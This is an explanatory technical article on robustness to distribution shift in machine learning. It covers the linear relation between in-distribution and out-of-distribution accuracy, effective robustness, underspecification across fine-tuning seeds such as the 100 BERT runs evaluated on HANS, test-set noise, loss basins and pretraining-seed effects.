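# When fine-tuned models with equal validation accuracy differ in robustness to distribution shift

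## In-distribution accuracy, out-of-distribution accuracy and the line that often links them

Many machine-learning models are made by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large, general dataset (a pretrained model) and training it further on data for one specific task. A team usually runs the full fine-tuning procedure several times, each time with its own settings and its own seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the initial weights of a new final layer and the order of the training examples. Each run also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments of training. The team then has to choose among dozens of candidate models from the same pipeline.

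The usual way to choose among fine-tuned models is to hold back some labelled data before training, measure the share of it that each model gets right, called its validation accuracy, and keep the model with the highest score. The held-back examples come from the same distribution as the training examples, so validation accuracy is a kind of in-distribution (ID) accuracy, and it estimates well how the model will do on new data from that distribution.

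Models are mostly used on data that differs somewhat from the data they were trained and validated on. For example, a hospital may buy a classifier trained on another hospital's slides, or a park may install new cameras. Accuracy on data for the same task from a different distribution is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Whether validation accuracy is a reliable way to choose a model for shifted data depends on how closely it correlates with OOD accuracy, which varies a good deal with the dataset and with how the candidate models were produced.

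### Satellite images from later years

FMoW-WILDS, a dataset of satellite photographs, illustrates the difference between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The task is to name the use of the land or building in each picture, out of 62 categories such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The training set holds 76,863 images from around the world, all from 2002 to 2013. The ID test uses another 11,327 images from the same years and places, and the OOD test uses 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018 for the same task. Researchers often make the OOD test harder by scoring a model on whichever of five world regions it is least accurate on, generally Africa, which adds a shift in geography to the shift in time.

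iWildCam-WILDS is a similar case, in which the model must identify the animal, if any, in a photo from a motion-triggered camera. The training photos come from 243 cameras. The ID test uses other photos from the same cameras, and the OOD test uses photos from 48 new cameras with their own angles, lighting and backgrounds. Many of the species are very rare, so researchers here use macro F1 instead of accuracy, because it weights every species equally regardless of how many photos it has.

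### How to plot models against each other

Seeing how ID and OOD accuracy vary together requires many models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained a large set of models on the same training distribution, varying the architecture, settings, seed and amount of data. They tested each model on an ID and an OOD test set and plotted it as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. The study covered more than 3,000 trained models and about 100,000 evaluations, counting checkpoints, and it included many older methods (random forests, nearest neighbours, logistic regression) as well as neural networks.

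Before they drew the points they stretched both axes. Accuracy cannot go below 0 or above 1, and a straight line on such a scale has to run out somewhere. A percentage point also means different things in different places: a model that goes from 98% to 99% has halved its errors, and one that goes from 50% to 51% has barely changed. The logit is one standard remedy:

logit(a) = ln(a / (1 − a))

The logit of an accuracy is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 at 50% accuracy, 1.39 at 80%, 2.94 at 95% and 4.60 at 99%, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%. The probit is the inverse of the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 97.7% into 2, because 97.7% of a normal distribution lies below two standard deviations above the mean. The choice between the two makes little practical difference.

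Rescaling the accuracies improves the linear fit modestly. On ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.2, two image test sets described below, Miller and colleagues got an R² of 0.98 with plain accuracies and 1.00 after either transformation. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the fitted line accounts for, and it equals 1 when every point sits on the line. Rescaling matters most when the models range from very low to very high accuracy.

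A line that is straight on the logit scale is a curve in ordinary percentages. Take an invented shift where

logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.5

If a model's OOD accuracy in logits is its ID accuracy in logits minus 0.5, its odds of a right answer are multiplied by about 0.61 under the shift. A model with 50% ID accuracy then gets 37.8% OOD, one with 80% gets 70.8%, and one with 95% gets 92.0%. The drop shrinks from 12.2 points to 9.2 to 3.0, so comparing models by the size of their drop makes the more accurate ones look more robust, even though they all lie on the same line.

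### What the plots showed in 2021

Theory gave little reason to expect a regular relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. The classical guarantees for learning under shift bound the difference between the two accuracies by some distance between the two distributions. A model's out-of-distribution accuracy can therefore fall anywhere in a band around its in-distribution accuracy, and the band is wide unless the distributions are close. Yet researchers who recreated the test sets of well-known image benchmarks had found that models lost accuracy on the new tests in a strikingly orderly way. Miller and colleagues investigated how widely this pattern holds.

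| Shift | What changes | R² of the line (probit scale) | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 | Small photos in ten classes, collected afresh from the same source | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | Web photos in 1,000 classes, test set rebuilt | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW-WILDS | Satellite images from later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam-WILDS, pretrained models | New camera sites | 0.881 | 66 |
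| iWildCam-WILDS, models trained from scratch | New camera sites | 0.536 | 63 |

The FMoW result is probably the most impressive of these, since nobody designed that shift to imitate the original test. Nearly every model falls close to a line that runs well away from the diagonal. The older bounds could not describe this pattern, because they make OOD accuracy predictable only when it is about equal to ID accuracy.

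The linear fit is much weaker on iWildCam, perhaps partly because the measurements are noisy. Many species have ten or fewer photos in the test set, so the F1 scores have wide error bars. When Miller and colleagues looked only at models trained without weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the error bars of all but one model reached the fitted line. The low R² could therefore reflect either a fairly good linear relationship with a lot of noise or a loose relationship.

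A line with an R² of 0.98 can be excellent for telling weak models from strong ones and still be nearly useless for ranking models that are already close, such as a team's twenty fine-tuned checkpoints. The R² describes a population that runs from very poor models to good ones (in the FMoW plots, anything above 10% ID accuracy), and most of the variation it accounts for is the difference between poor and good. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the OOD accuracies of such a population have a standard deviation of 1 on the logit scale. With an R² of 0.98, the scatter around the line then has a standard deviation of about 0.14 logits, which is 2.6 percentage points for models near 76% OOD accuracy. On the line above, two seeds of one pipeline that score 84.0% and 84.5% on ID data differ in expected OOD accuracy by 0.7 points, which is much smaller than the scatter.

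Miller and colleagues conjectured that, for shifts such as CIFAR-10 to its reproductions, ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, or FMoW, the line gives the OOD accuracy of every ordinarily trained model to within one percentage point. If that holds, two such models with identical ID accuracy can differ by at most two points under the shift. The conjecture covers only models that saw no data beyond the task's own training distribution, so it excludes fine-tuned models. It is also hard to check at that precision, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 2,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10.2's test set, has a 95% confidence interval of nearly two points on each side.

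### What training choices do to a model's position

The experiments most relevant to choosing between candidates from one pipeline held the dataset fixed and varied the training. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues changed three things in turn for a simple linear classifier, a somewhat better classical method and a family of ResNets (a standard type of image network).

They varied the hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the depth of the network. The ranges were very wide, with learning rates for the ResNets running from 0.00001 to 10. They also tested each ResNet after every one of its 350 epochs (full passes through the training data), and trained on random subsets of between 1,000 and 40,000 of the 50,000 training images. In all three experiments the models moved along the line already established by the wider population,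 with an R² of 0.99. Badly tuned or half-trained models did worse on both tests, by about the amounts the line gives.

The same three experiments on the satellite images gave the same result when the OOD score was average accuracy, with an R² above 0.99 in every setting. With worst-region accuracy, the fit was somewhat weaker, but R² stayed above 0.91.

Miller and colleagues pointed out that where the line holds for the shifts one cares about, choosing the best model for shifted data reduces to choosing the best model on in-distribution data. A team could then keep selecting models by validation accuracy. But Miller and colleagues had already found shifts where the line does not hold, notably in the Camelyon17 tumour slides.

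The models in those experiments, however, were trained from scratch, and pretraining can change the line. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or the satellite images did better on both tests and stayed on the same line as the models without pretraining. On the camera-trap images, the fine-tuned models followed a different line, which is why the table has two rows for that dataset.

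Weight decay, a routine fine-tuning setting, also changed the relation between ID and OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned ten architectures over a grid of four learning rates and three weight-decay values, and the models with nonzero weight decay tended to lie above the line formed by those with none. The models that scored best on both tests used no weight decay, however, so it did not raise the best accuracy on either. This is a small observation from an appendix, but it differs from the CIFAR-10 results, where weight decay only moved models along the line.

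### Effective robustness

Once a line has been fitted, a model's distance from it is a natural measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced this measure a year before the large study, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, which compared 204 ImageNet models. They motivated it with two hypothetical models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and the second scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for the first. Ranking by OOD accuracy alone mixes up how good a model is in general with how well it withstands the shift.

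Their remedy was to ask how a model does on shifted data compared with what is normal for its ID accuracy. Let β(x) be the OOD accuracy that the line gives for a model with ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f))

where acc_in and acc_out are its ID and OOD accuracies. The fit happens on the logit (or probit) scale, but the subtraction happens in ordinary percentage points, after converting the line's value back. A model on the line has ρ = 0, and one above it has positive effective robustness.

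We can use the invented line from before, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.5, to show how effective robustness can change during a fine-tuning run. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 80% ID and 74% OOD. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386, and subtracting 0.5 gives 0.886, which converts back to 70.8%. The checkpoint's effective robustness is therefore 74 − 70.8 = 3.2 points. If a later checkpoint scores 84% ID and 76.5% OOD, the same calculation gives 1.658 − 0.5 = 1.158, or 76.1%, so effective robustness has fallen to 0.4 points.

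The later checkpoint is still better on both tests. A model on the line would gain 5.3 points of OOD accuracy in moving from 80% to 84% ID accuracy. This one gained only 2.5, losing most of its initial advantage over the line, but it is the better choice for a team that wants the highest accuracy on shifted data. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found this pattern in real pretrained image models and warned that effective robustness is different from absolute OOD accuracy.

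Making a model less accurate can raise its effective robustness. Miller and colleagues describe doing this by replacing the model's answers with random guesses on some fraction of inputs. For example, suppose a ten-class model sits on the invented line at 84% ID and 76.1% OOD accuracy. If random guesses replace half its answers, its accuracy falls to 47% ID and about 43% OOD. The line gives only 35% OOD accuracy for a model with 47% ID accuracy, so the altered model has an effective robustness of about 8 points.

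Taori and colleagues anticipated the general problem and proposed a companion measure, relative robustness, which is the OOD accuracy after an intervention minus the OOD accuracy before it. Here it is −33 points. Their data contained a milder example. Models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test built from neighbouring video frames, but the relative robustness of the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points. These models were more accurate on the shifted frames than their in-distribution accuracy predicted, but less accurate there than the plain models they derived from.

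Measured values of effective robustness are mostly small. In 2020, the main high-accuracy models above the ImageNet-V2 line had trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, and Taori and colleagues give values of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.1 points for three of them. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had a value of −0.23. A year later, Andreassen and colleagues still called values above one point exceedingly rare among finished models, so the 3.2 points in the example would be unusually large.

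A model's effective robustness also depends on which models are used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 ImageNet models without special robustness training. On the camera-trap data, pretrained models and models trained from scratch follow separate lines, so a fine-tuned model's effective robustness can be zero relative to one line and clearly different from zero relative to the other.

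### The ratio that goes by the same name

Some researchers use "effective robustness" to mean OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy. Ponnock (2026) does so in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, acknowledging that this conflicts with the line-based definition. He interprets the ratio as the fraction of a model's skill that survives the shift. The ratio is attractive because it can be computed without fitting a line to a large population of other models.

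When two models have the same ID accuracy, the ratio and the distance from the line always rank them the same way, because both then depend only on OOD accuracy. This is one reason to prefer matched-accuracy comparisons, in which researchers pick checkpoints with equal ID accuracy before comparing anything else. When ID accuracy differs, the two definitions can disagree. For example, a model that moves along the invented line from 80% ID and 70.8% OOD accuracy to 84% and 76.1% has an effective robustness of zero at both ends, but its ratio rises from 0.885 to 0.906. The two can even move in opposite directions. A run that goes from 80% and 72% to 84% and 76.3% loses one point of effective robustness (1.2 to 0.2) while its ratio rises from 0.900 to 0.908.

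Ponnock's data contain such a reversal. He trained small image models to imitate a pretrained teacher's attention maps, which show which parts of an image the teacher's layers draw on. The fifteen runs stopped at different epochs. Measured by the ratio, robustness rose with the stopping epoch, with a correlation of +0.978. Measured by distance from a fitted line, the correlation was negative, between −0.56 and −0.85 depending on which models he used for the fit. The models that stopped later gained OOD accuracy, but less than the line predicts from their gains in ID accuracy.

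Ponnock added the second calculation afterwards as a check. His line is based on at most 24 models that span only 82.5% to 89.3% ID accuracy, so the evidence for it is weak. However, the sign was negative with all three choices of baseline. The claim that models "become more robust with longer training" can therefore be true or false of the same set of runs, depending on the definition of robustness.

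### Four things "decoupling" can mean

When ID and OOD accuracy don't move together, people tend to call them decoupled. The term can describe at least four situations, which have rather different consequences for someone who chooses models by validation accuracy.

One is vertical spread, where models with the same ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy. This can happen even when the trend across the whole population is strong, as the arithmetic about R² showed. Validation accuracy then still separates weak models from strong ones, but it can't be used to choose between candidates that tie.

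A model's effective robustness, its distance from the line, can change over time or from one setting to another. In the fine-tuning example, both accuracies rise while this distance shrinks. Choosing by validation accuracy does no harm there, because the later checkpoint is more accurate on both distributions. It does harm only if the loss of effective robustness outweighs the general improvement, so that OOD accuracy falls.

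When the line has a negative slope, models that do better on ID data do worse on OOD data. This could happen with camera traps. Suppose one species appears mostly at a few snowy sites in the training set, so that snow is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label there but not elsewhere. Models that rely more on snow would be more accurate at the training sites and less accurate at new ones. Choosing the model with the highest validation accuracy would then tend to select one that does badly at new sites, and a team without OOD labels would have no warning.

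The last possibility is that there is no trend, so a model's ID accuracy does not help predict its OOD accuracy anywhere in the range. Choosing a model for OOD accuracy by its validation accuracy is then about as good as choosing at random.

A small set of runs often can't show whether in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, move in opposite directions or are unrelated across a wider population of models. If ten seeds all land within half a point of each other on ID accuracy, a plot of those ten alone will look like no trend in any of these cases, because their ID accuracies differ too little to reveal one.

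## Fine-tuning runs that tie on validation accuracy and differ under shift

When a team repeats one fine-tuning pipeline with different seeds, the runs usually reach similar in-distribution (ID) accuracy. If their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy varies widely, the team could end up with any of several rather different models when it selects by validation accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this condition underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* and looked for it in image, text and medical models.

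### What underspecification means

Let F be the set of models that a pipeline could return, and let A* be the highest ID accuracy that any of them reaches. For a small tolerance ε, say half a percentage point, define

F_ε = { f in F : acc_in(f) ≥ A* − ε }

This set holds every model whose ID accuracy comes within ε of the best. Under a given shift, its spread is

spread(ε) = max acc_out(f) − min acc_out(f), over all f in F_ε

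A pipeline is underspecified with respect to that shift if F_ε contains many models and the spread is large. D'Amour and colleagues didn't include an explicit ε in their definition, referring instead to models with similar predictive risk, meaning similar expected loss on ID data. But any test has to pick a tolerance, and if it is too generous, the ordinary linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy adds to the spread. On the invented line used earlier, logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 0.5, models with 83.6% and 84.8% ID accuracy differ by 1.6 points OOD without any underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues guarded against this by checking whether OOD accuracy still follows ID accuracy inside the set, which would mean the set is too wide.

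D'Amour and colleagues show how this happens with a textbook epidemic model. It has two parameters, a transmission rate β and an average infectious period of D days. In the early weeks almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 5 and β = 0.4 with D = 10 both give a growth rate of 0.3 per day and fit the early counts equally well. But the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 23% with the first pair and about 40% with the second. When they started the fitting procedure from different values of D, they got different pairs and widely varying forecasts.

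They found the same thing in a real linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are near-duplicates, so they built 1,000 predictors that differed in which duplicate they used. All of them did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. On non-British participants their errors varied far more, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135.

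Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem that D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure, where the model that does best ID has to do badly elsewhere. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they think are cancerous. A network trained on such photos gets its best ID accuracy by using the ink, so we'd expect every well-trained run to have the same flaw. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the tied models may do well under the shift, and which one the pipeline returns is more or less an accident. A drop in accuracy that is the same for every seed therefore suggests a structural failure, while one that varies across seeds suggests underspecification.

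### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top and the order of the training examples.

The task was natural language inference, in which a model labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, as entailment (the premise implies the hypothesis), contradiction or neutral. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him". McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and measured ID accuracy on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs.

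For OOD accuracy they used HANS, a set of sentence pairs built from templates to expose shortcuts. In one pair, the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply the hypothesis "The lawyer visited the doctor", but the two sentences contain the same words. Entailed pairs in MNLI tend to share many words, so a model can do well there by answering "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses words from the premise. This lexical overlap heuristic relies on a spurious feature and fails when the subject and object are swapped.

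HANS also contains pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer. A model that always follows the heuristic scores 100% on those pairs and 0% on the swaps, while random guessing scores 50% on both. Accuracy on the swaps therefore measures fairly directly how much a run depends on word overlap.

| Test | Lowest run | Highest run | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI held-out pairs (ID) | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% | under 0.5 |
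| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
| HANS, prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| HANS, relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| HANS, conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| HANS, passive | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

All five HANS rows contain pairs on which the overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer. On four of them, runs with nearly the same accuracy on MNLI range from nearly always wrong to mostly right, and the average run does worse than guessing.

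In the passive row, by contrast, the seeds hardly differed. Its pairs resemble "The student was stopped by the doctor" with the hypothesis "The student stopped the doctor", and none of the 100 runs got more than 4% of them right. This looks like a structural failure, or at least a failure that no fine-tuning run from this starting point avoids. The same pipeline can therefore be underspecified for one sentence pattern and reliably wrong on another.

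HANS differs from ordinary shifts, such as a change of hospital or camera, because its makers designed it to separate models that use a shortcut from models that don't. The 66-point range shows how much models with equal validation accuracy can differ on the inputs that best reveal the difference, so it is a poor guide to how much they would differ on a typical new source of text.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds in language models

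McCoy and colleagues held the pretrained weights fixed and conjectured that runs would vary even more if pretraining also started afresh each time. D'Amour and colleagues looked into this a year later by pretraining a larger version of BERT from scratch five times on the same data, changing only the seed, and then fine-tuning each of the five models 20 times on MNLI. With the resulting 100 models, they could separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

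ID accuracy again ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%. Every model was also evaluated on HANS and on a second group of stress tests, which are test sets that each probe one specific behaviour. The tests in this second group alter ordinary MNLI pairs by adding spelling errors, negation words or meaningless phrases such as "and true is true". Accuracy varied much more across models on most of these tests than on MNLI.

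ID accuracy predicted the differences poorly. Across the 100 models, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.27. For the negation tests, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.09. The main exceptions were the spelling tests, at 0.40 and 0.43. A sentence with a typo is much closer to ordinary MNLI text than a HANS template is, so small real differences in ID accuracy probably carry over to the spelling tests.

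Scores on the different stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated. A run that did well on HANS was hardly more likely than any other to do well on negation or numerical reasoning. So there may be no generally robust seed, and picking a run by one stress test would tell a team little about how it does on the others.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how far models rely on gender stereotypes. They fine-tuned the same five BERTs, again 20 times each, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%. They also measured the correlation between each model's preferences and the actual share of women in each profession, which is irrelevant to the right answer in their test sentences. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. This reliance on stereotypes had a rank correlation of 0.08 with accuracy on the main task, so a model could be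 accurate without relying heavily on the stereotype.

### The same experiment on images

D'Amour and colleagues tested two kinds of image model. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, from scratch on ImageNet. They also took a larger network (BiT, or Big Transfer) pretrained on 300 million other images and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. All 30 BiT runs started from the same pretrained model, so any difference between them arose during fine-tuning.

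They tested all 80 models on ImageNet-C, which applies artificial corruptions such as blur to the ordinary test images, and on ObjectNet, which contains photos of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 runs from scratch | BiT, 30 fine-tunings of one model |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ID) | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
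| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The variation between runs is up to about 20 times larger on the corrupted images than on ImageNet, but most of it is small in absolute terms. A standard deviation of 0.8 points would rarely change anyone's judgment of a model, and the runs vary much less here than on HANS. The BiT models were far more accurate than the ResNets on every shift, but their accuracy still varied between runs, and on low-contrast images it varied more than the ResNets' did.

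ID accuracy was most informative on ObjectNet, where its rank correlation with ObjectNet accuracy was 0.47 for the BiT runs (interval 0.13 to 0.71) and 0.22 for the ResNets (interval includes zero). For the corruptions, the intervals all included zero. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 30 or 50 runs, so one can conclude little more than that ID accuracy and accuracy under shift are weakly related.

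### How much of the variation is measurement noise

Runs would differ somewhat in measured accuracy even if they were all equally good, because a test set is a finite sample. The usual yardstick is the binomial standard error. If a model's true accuracy is p and we test it on n randomly drawn items, the measured accuracy varies around p with a standard deviation of

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For MNLI, with p = 0.84 and n = 9,815, the binomial standard error is 0.37 points. A hundred draws from a normal distribution typically span about five standard deviations, so sampling error alone should spread the 100 BERTs over nearly two points. They span only 1.2 points.

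This is because McCoy and colleagues tested all 100 models on the same examples. The binomial formula applies when each model gets a fresh sample, which may be easier or harder than the others. When every model gets the same sample, an easy one raises all the scores and creates no differences. Of the 9,815 pairs, there were 6,526 that every run got right and 526 that every run got wrong. These make up 72% of the test set and contribute nothing to the differences between runs.

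The remaining items give a better estimate of how much accuracy varies by chance. If a share e of the runs gets an item wrong, the chance that exactly one of two randomly chosen runs gets it right is 2e(1 − e). McCoy and colleagues report that two runs gave different labels on 6.9% of items on average, so the average of e(1 − e) is at most 3.45%. If errors on different items are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs is at most √(0.0345 / 9,815), or 0.19 points. The observed range of 1.2 points suggests a standard deviation of about 0.24. The runs therefore probably differed slightly in true ID accuracy, by perhaps a tenth or two of a point, and the rest was noise.

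The binomial error is still the right figure for judging how far a measured 84% might be from one model's accuracy on all data of this kind.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked this reasoning out properly. The variance we see between runs on a test set of n items has two parts. One is the variance in accuracy on the whole underlying distribution, which reflects genuine differences between models. The other comes from the particular items in the sample. On average over test sets,

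variance on the test set = (1 − 1/n) × true variance + (average variance per item) / n

The variance per item is e(1 − e), as above. With enough runs, we can measure every other term in this equation and solve for the true variance.

Jordan applied this to 60,000 runs of a small image network on CIFAR-10. Measured accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between runs. Independent errors would give 0.145 (the binomial formula would have given about 0.23), so almost all of the variation was noise. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.033 points. Jordan also split the test set in half, and the best quarter of runs on one half were 0.02 points better than average on the other. In such a case, training many seeds and keeping the one with the highest validation accuracy gains almost nothing, even on ID data.

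True accuracy varies more between runs under shift. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet, and their true accuracy on the ordinary validation distribution had a standard deviation of 0.034 points. The standard deviation was 0.071 on ImageNet-V2, which closely imitates the original test set, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the same classes. With the ImageNet-Sketch spread, the best and worst of 50 runs will differ by more than a point on average. Jordan saw a similar increase on two other shifted test sets and could not explain it.

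D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a different method. They calculated how much accuracy would vary between runs if errors were distributed at random among the models. The observed variation was consistent with chance on ImageNet (p = 0.203 for the ResNets and 0.474 for BiT) but larger than chance would be likely to produce on ObjectNet (p = 0.002 and below 0.001, respectively).

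Small test sets can make noise look like underspecification, which makes some of the medical results fragile. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a skin-condition classifier ten times and found that accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. They then shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much variation chance alone would produce. The result for type II (437 images) was consistent with noise (p = 0.29). For type IV (798 images), p was 0.03, but they called the analysis exploratory. The evidence was somewhat better for a model that detects diabetic eye disease, which they also fine-tuned ten times. Its performance varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data, and a test that accounted for the small sample of 287 images gave p = 0.007.

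Noise of this sort can't explain the HANS results. Even with only 100 swapped pairs, the binomial standard error at 19% accuracy would be under 4 points, and the standard deviation across runs is 17 points. The variation is so large because a run that gets one swap wrong tends to get the others wrong too. This makes the differences between runs real, but it also means that a HANS category is closer to one test item repeated many times than to a broad sample of language.

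Some fine-tuning runs also differ in ID accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase task with only 3,668 training examples. The standard deviation of true ID accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Some seeds of the larger model were therefore much worse than others, and validation accuracy was useful for filtering them out. D'Amour and colleagues saw no such instability with large BERT on MNLI.

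### Counter-evidence from WILDS

Runs don't always vary much more OOD than ID. The 2021 paper that introduced WILDS, the collection that includes FMoW-WILDS and iWildCam-WILDS, reported an average standard deviation between runs of 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 points ID. This average leaves out two datasets, and it can hide a wide gap on individual datasets such as the Camelyon17 tumour slides, where results differ a great deal between seeds.

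A ratio of 1.3 is far below the ratios on HANS and ImageNet-C. There are several possible reasons, and nobody has separated their effects. The WILDS runs didn't tie on ID data. Their ID standard deviation of 2.0 points is roughly eight times that of the 100 BERTs, so part of the OOD variation may reflect differences in ID accuracy. Some WILDS training sets also mix data from many sources, such as the 243 cameras in iWildCam, which gives a model some chance to learn what changes from one source to the next. The WILDS shifts were also not chosen to test for a particular shortcut.

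If that's right, the spread depends mostly on whether the shift tests behavior that the training data didn't determine. The spread on HANS is then of little use for predicting the spread on satellite images.

### Two basins among the hundred BERTs

McCoy and colleagues guessed that the loss surface, which is the loss as a function of the model's weights, has many local minima that are equally easy to reach, so small random differences between runs decide where each one ends up. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined the loss surface between McCoy's fine-tuned models.

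Their method starts from weight interpolation. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, then αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1, is a blend of the two. Moving α from 0 to 1 traces a straight path from one model to the other, and we can measure the loss L at each point along it. The height of the barrier between the models is

barrier(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

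For example, if both models have a loss of 0.5 and the worst blend has a loss of 0.7, the barrier is 0.2. If there is practically no barrier, the two models are in the same basin, a single valley of the landscape. Juneja and colleagues used a slightly stricter measure, the convexity gap, defined as the highest barrier on any stretch of the path. They computed it for pairs of models on ordinary MNLI data and used it to group the models.

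The BERTs fell into two basins. Models in the larger basin tended to do better on the HANS items that break the lexical overlap heuristic, while those in the smaller basin behaved more as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. Earlier work on images, however, had found that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights end up in one basin.

The runs in the two basins learned different shortcuts, so which of them look more robust depends on the test. HANS also covers the constituent heuristic, where a model assumes that a sentence implies any complete clause inside it. Such a model would wrongly conclude from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept. The models that resisted this error best tended to be in the bag-of-words basin.

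Juneja and colleagues also tested a popular alternative explanation, that models in flat, wide minima generalize better than those in sharp ones. Sharpness predicted HANS accuracy poorly, and basin membership predicted it much better. They found similar groups on a task of detecting duplicate questions, where they also tracked runs during training. Runs near the edge of the shortcut-using group sometimes moved into the larger group. Runs near the centre of either group moved further into it, so longer training would not have moved them out.

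They measured the barriers on ID data alone, so ID data contains information about which strategy a run has adopted, although mainly in how the runs relate to each other. The accuracies were also somewhat informative, since the two groups of MNLI models had significantly different distributions of ID accuracy.

### Pretraining as a lottery

Those 100 models were all fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, so the basins can only explain differences that arise during fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, studied differences that arise during pretraining. They pretrained 278 small language models that differed only in their seed, which sets the initial weights and data order, and then fine-tuned each one on the same new task.

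Pretraining a real language model 278 times would be very expensive, so the researchers built a miniature world of 5,175 cities. The pretraining text consists of statements about the cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appears only as an ID string, never with its coordinates, so a model has to infer the map from these statements. The cities form two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world.

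The fine-tuning task is to give the angle between two line segments, each joining two cities. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct. Every training example uses four cities from the same group. The ID test uses new examples of that kind, and the OOD test mixes cities from both groups. To do well on the OOD test, a model needs a single map that places both groups correctly.

All 278 models ended pretraining with losses within 5% of each other. After fine-tuning, their out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of the 278 runs, 216 failed, scoring no higher than 0.205, which Yang and Park treat as indistinguishable from not having a joint map. Only 15 runs reached 0.30. Median in-distribution (ID) accuracy was 0.89, and many runs that failed the OOD test did as well on the ID test as runs that passed.

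Pretraining loss and ID accuracy after fine-tuning are both easy to measure, and both correlated with OOD accuracy (−0.41 and 0.51), but neither reliably identified the best runs. Among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss, only two were in the top 15 for OOD accuracy, about what a random pick would give. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of the models from checkpoints with nearly the same loss, OOD accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

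The fine-tuning seed had a smaller effect than the pretraining seed. Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen pretrained models ten times each. The pretraining seed accounted for 74% of the variance in OOD accuracy, and differences between fine-tuning runs of the same model accounted for the rest. In a separate set of seven models, chosen to cover the whole range of outcomes, the pretraining seed accounted for 90%.

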